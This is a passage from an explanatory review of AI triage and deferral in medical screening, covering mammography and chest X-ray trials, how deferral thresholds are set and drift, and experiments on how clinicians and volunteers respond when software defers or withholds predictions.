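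A much larger trial began in England in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026) reports that it tests whether software can replace the second reader. As in MASAI, exams with one human reader would not show what happens when no human reads the exam.

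Software can also clear chest X-rays without a human reading them. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026) found that such software cleared 42.3% of X-rays on average and had a sensitivity of 97.8%. The share cleared ranged from 15.0% to 99.8% across publications, largely because some samples contained far more sick people than others, so a high share does not show that the software is good.

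A high sensitivity also does not show that an unread X-ray is safe. Suppose the software clears 548 of every 1,000 X-rays, as it did in the largest sample, and 100 of the 1,000 are abnormal. With a sensitivity of 97.8%, it would clear 2.2 abnormal X-rays, or one in every 250 that nobody reads. The same sensitivity would be much safer in breast screening, where disease is rarer.

### Thresholds set in advance

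These studies provide little evidence about what happens when training rewards a system for choosing to defer. In the mammography studies, the thresholds came from earlier data, and the software did not learn from the consequences of its own triage.

| Study | Where the thresholds came from | Funding or company involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Leibig and colleagues | Validation data from six sites | Funded by Vara, which employed some of the researchers |
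| CoDoC | Past cases, with the diagnostic program unchanged | Funded by Google |
| PRAIM | Separate past data, with about 60% of exams tagged normal | Two researchers worked at Vara, which makes the software |
| MASAI | A fixed cut-off on the risk score | Funded by the Swedish Cancer Society, regional cancer centers and the government |
| GEMINI | The vendor's settings, based on past data from the same site | Staff of the software's developers among the authors |

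Leibig and colleagues applied some optimization pressure by picking the best pair of thresholds on their validation data. If they had fitted the thresholds too closely to those data, the gain in sensitivity should have shrunk on new exams. Sensitivity rose by 3.6 percentage points on the validation data, 4.0 on new women from the same sites and 2.6 at the two new sites, so most of the gain remained.

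Liu and colleagues provide the only direct evidence here about a deferral rule trained together with the diagnosis. They adjusted the loss to encourage more deferral and checked whether accuracy on the remaining patients improved. Accuracy improved steadily with uncertainty measures as inputs. Without them, both the deferral rate and the accuracy fluctuated on the heart attack task, so adjusting the loss to get more human readings might not have made the system safer.

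PRAIM's developers updated the software's models three times during the study without using the study's data. MASAI's favorable result applies to one triage rule used in one program. If a developer retrained the software to clear more exams, earlier interval cancer results would not show that the new version was safe, and collecting new results would take at least two years.

Keeping the thresholds fixed is also risky, because the scores can drift. In GEMINI, the software flagged 14.6% of exams for recall, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site. The vendor had recommended recalibrating the software, but the researchers lacked the time and approvals. When Google's software ran at 12 UK sites, its thresholds needed recalibration because the exams differed too much from earlier ones.

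An operator could recalibrate without knowing any diagnoses by moving the threshold until the software again clears, say, 60% of exams. But if the new exams contain more cancers or the software ranks them less accurately, it will miss more cancers while clearing the same share of exams.

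## How people respond when a system defers to them

Losses for learning to defer assume that people will be as accurate on the cases a system passes to them as they were in the recorded answers. Experiments with online volunteers and with clinicians have found mixed evidence for this assumption.

### Photographs that software could not judge

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. The task was to decide whether each photograph contained an animal, which might be distant or camouflaged. Software scored the photographs and deferred on the approximately 1% whose scores fell within a range the researchers had chosen using volunteers' recorded answers.

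They then showed each of 198 people 80 deferred photographs, chosen so that the software's prediction was right on exactly half. Each person judged 20 photographs under each of four conditions, which differed in whether people saw the software's prediction and whether they saw a note that the software had deferred. The table gives the share of right answers. The two approximate figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues report.

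| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No note about the deferral | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Note about the deferral | 61.9% | about 59% |

People did best when they saw a note that the model had deferred but did not see its prediction. Bondi and colleagues think the note made people expect a hard photograph and concentrate more, but they did not measure how long people looked.

There is better evidence on why the predictions did harm. Without any message, people agreed with the software on 69.6% of the photographs it got right and 44.9% of those it got wrong, so there were more judgments for a wrong prediction to change. Showing the prediction without the note raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points where the software was right and lowered it by 8.7 points where it was wrong. Each change is roughly one in six of the judgments that would otherwise have disagreed with the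 software, which means people followed wrong predictions about as readily as correct ones.

The harm therefore depends on how often the software is right. If those two effects stayed the same, showing the prediction would help if the software was right on more than 63% of the deferred photographs. The software was right on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred, from which the researchers picked their 80. At that rate, the harm from showing the prediction would be only about 0.7 points.

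Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, found no benefit from telling people that a system had deferred to them. They asked 196 people to label distorted pictures of everyday objects. Their software deferred a picture when it estimated that a person was more likely to label it correctly than the software was. People who knew the pictures had been deferred to them labelled 84.5% correctly, compared with 83.7% for people who received deferred pictures without knowing it. A third group, given randomly chosen pictures, labelled 67.1% correctly.

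The kind of deferral may explain the difference. Bondi and colleagues' photographs were hard for both people and the software, so a warning could prompt people to look more closely. Hemmer and colleagues' software picked images that suited people, which left less room for improvement. But their study could also have missed a real effect. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 5 points, which includes the 3.5-point gain in the Serengeti experiment.

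### Clinicians who saw only some of the predictions

A medical system may make several predictions about one patient and withhold only some of them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. A patient may have any combination of the three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each cause has its own treatment, so the clinicians made three treatment decisions per patient, with the software only advising them.

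Jabbour and colleagues had each clinician treat three patients without software and then six with it. They randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to use a version that replaced some predictions with the message "the model defers to you". They used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. Of the 135 predictions for 45 patients, they withheld 28, of which only about 10% were right. The table covers the decisions those 28 predictions were about.

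| | No software | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the bad predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about the level without software, but missed treatments were still as common as when clinicians saw the bad predictions.

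The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. The changes were smaller for diagnoses, which the researchers had named in advance as their main outcome. Diagnostic accuracy was 63% without software and 62% with withheld predictions. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46% and false ones fell from 28% to 21%, but either change could be due to chance. This pattern suggests that clinicians wanted more evidence before diagnosing a condition, not that they had become worse at recognizing it.

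All the clinicians worked without software first, so tiredness could have affected the comparison. Tiredness seems unlikely to explain the misses, because accuracy on the other 107 decisions rose from 76% to 83% in the group with withheld predictions. Overall accuracy, weighted by the number of decisions in each set, was roughly 73% without software, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with the bad ones withheld. The abstaining software was still the most useful version, although a real rejector can't consult the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold.

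### Why clinicians missed more

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may take an abstention as a sign that the condition is absent. They tried to prevent this by having clinicians in that group select, before using the software, a statement that it "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that clinicians should make their own assessment, but missed treatments still rose. The check may not have worked, since clinicians could not continue until they chose the right statement, and choosing it once doesn't show that they remembered it six patients later.

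Another possible cause is availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely because it comes to mind easily. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia may settle on heart failure. The experiment did not test this, but a future one could withhold all three predictions for some patients. That should reduce the misses if the visible scores were drawing attention away from the hidden condition.

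Experience with decision-support software may also matter. Missed treatments rose from 30% to 43% among clinicians who had never used it in their practice, but only from 35% to 37% among those who had. However, those who had used it were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups reliably.

Clinicians rated the cases as slightly harder when the software abstained (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 without software). This fits Bondi and colleagues' idea that a deferral signals difficulty, but expecting a harder case did not lead these clinicians to miss less.

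### How an optimal rule becomes wrong

Suppose 100 patients have similar test results, 50 of them have pneumonia, and a missed case does three times as much harm as a false diagnosis. The table uses Jabbour and colleagues' diagnostic error rates for a clinician before and after a system starts deferring to her, and invented error rates for the software.

| Who decides | Missed cases | False diagnoses | All errors | Loss |
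|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician, according to past records | 19.5 | 14 | 33.5 | 72.5 |
| Software | 20 | 16 | 36 | 76 |
| Clinician, after the software defers | 23 | 10.5 | 33.5 | 79.5 |

In practice, deferring these patients raises the loss by 3.5, so the software should keep them. According to the records, however, deferring them reduces the loss by 3.5. The clinician makes the same total number of errors in both cases, so a hospital that tracked only her accuracy would not notice the problem.

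Retraining on the answers she gave after deferrals would correct the estimate for these patients. But the new rule would send her a different set of patients, and her error rates might change again.

### When deferral changes how common disease is

Triage can change a person's error rates even when she gets no message from the system, because it changes how often disease appears in the cases she reads. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

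Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, showed a similar effect in a hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of exams showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 exams in one sitting and missed 12%. They also flagged 27% of the healthy exams, compared with 20% before, though that difference could be due to chance. Besides the higher frequency of cancer, the later session differed in that the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient's care depended on their answers.

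*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things hardly changed. The shift was larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right. Radiologists rarely get such feedback, so some laboratory results probably exaggerate the shift in clinics. Smaller studies also tended to find larger shifts, which may mean that studies with weak results went unpublished.

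Triage should make radiologists more likely to suspect cancer in the exams it sends them, because more of those exams show cancer. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had radiologists read 758 old screening mammograms, half of them from women who received a cancer diagnosis within two years. The original screening had found 61% of the cancers and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women. In the study, the radiologists found 81% of the cancers and cleared only 67% of the healthy women, although nobody had told them how many exams showed cancer. These radiologists had not done the original screening and could not see the women's earlier mammograms, so the frequency of cancer may not explain the whole difference.

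Real triage changes the frequency of cancer much less among the exams it marks for attention. In the German PRAIM study, cancer was a little over twice as common among the exams the software left untagged as among all exams, but about 36 times rarer among those it tagged as normal. The greater danger is therefore that radiologists will overlook cancers in exams tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues found that radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on an exam tagged as normal and 67 seconds on any other. They may have searched the tagged exams less carefully, but normal exams are also quicker to judge, and the researchers could not measure reading times without the software.

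In the screening studies that Ciurescu and colleagues reviewed, the change in recalls with AI ranged from a 21% fall in a US practice to a 13% rise in a Spanish program, whereas the Swedish experiment would suggest a consistent rise. Ciurescu and colleagues attribute the differences between programs to where each one set its triage threshold and how it settled disagreements. In these programs, the software also helped radiologists in other ways, which could hide a shift in the radiologists' own threshold.

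### What the system should tell the person

The best-supported advice is to hide the software's prediction on a deferred case, unless tests show that such predictions are right often enough to help. Bondi et al. and Jabbour et al. both found that people did better without poor predictions. The clinical result probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers withheld predictions they knew were mostly wrong.

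The evidence for announcing the deferral is weaker. Announcing it helped in the Serengeti experiment but made no clear difference in Hemmer and colleagues' experiment. Jabbour and colleagues did not test withholding predictions without a message, so they could not separate the effect of the message from that of the missing prediction. Even so, hiding the deferral would be hard to justify when a clinician expects three predictions and sees two.

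A message could also explain what the deferral means, but the right explanation depends on how the software decides to defer. If it defers because it is uncertain, the message can warn that this is no evidence against disease. If it sorts cases by risk, the group a case falls into is evidence about disease. In PRAIM, an untagged exam was about 80 times as likely to show cancer as a tagged one, so a message calling the sorting neutral would be false. The system could state how common the disease is in each group, but none of these experiments tested such a message, and stating a very low frequency might make radiologists miss more cases.

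Wording can affect the result too. *The message matters* reports that changing the form of software's yes-or-no recommendations affected how well people detected rare cancers. A hospital should therefore test its own message on the kinds of cases its system defers, and count missed disease separately from false alarms. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely insert exams with known outcomes into radiologists' normal work. This would measure radiologists' error rates under the conditions the deferral rule creates.
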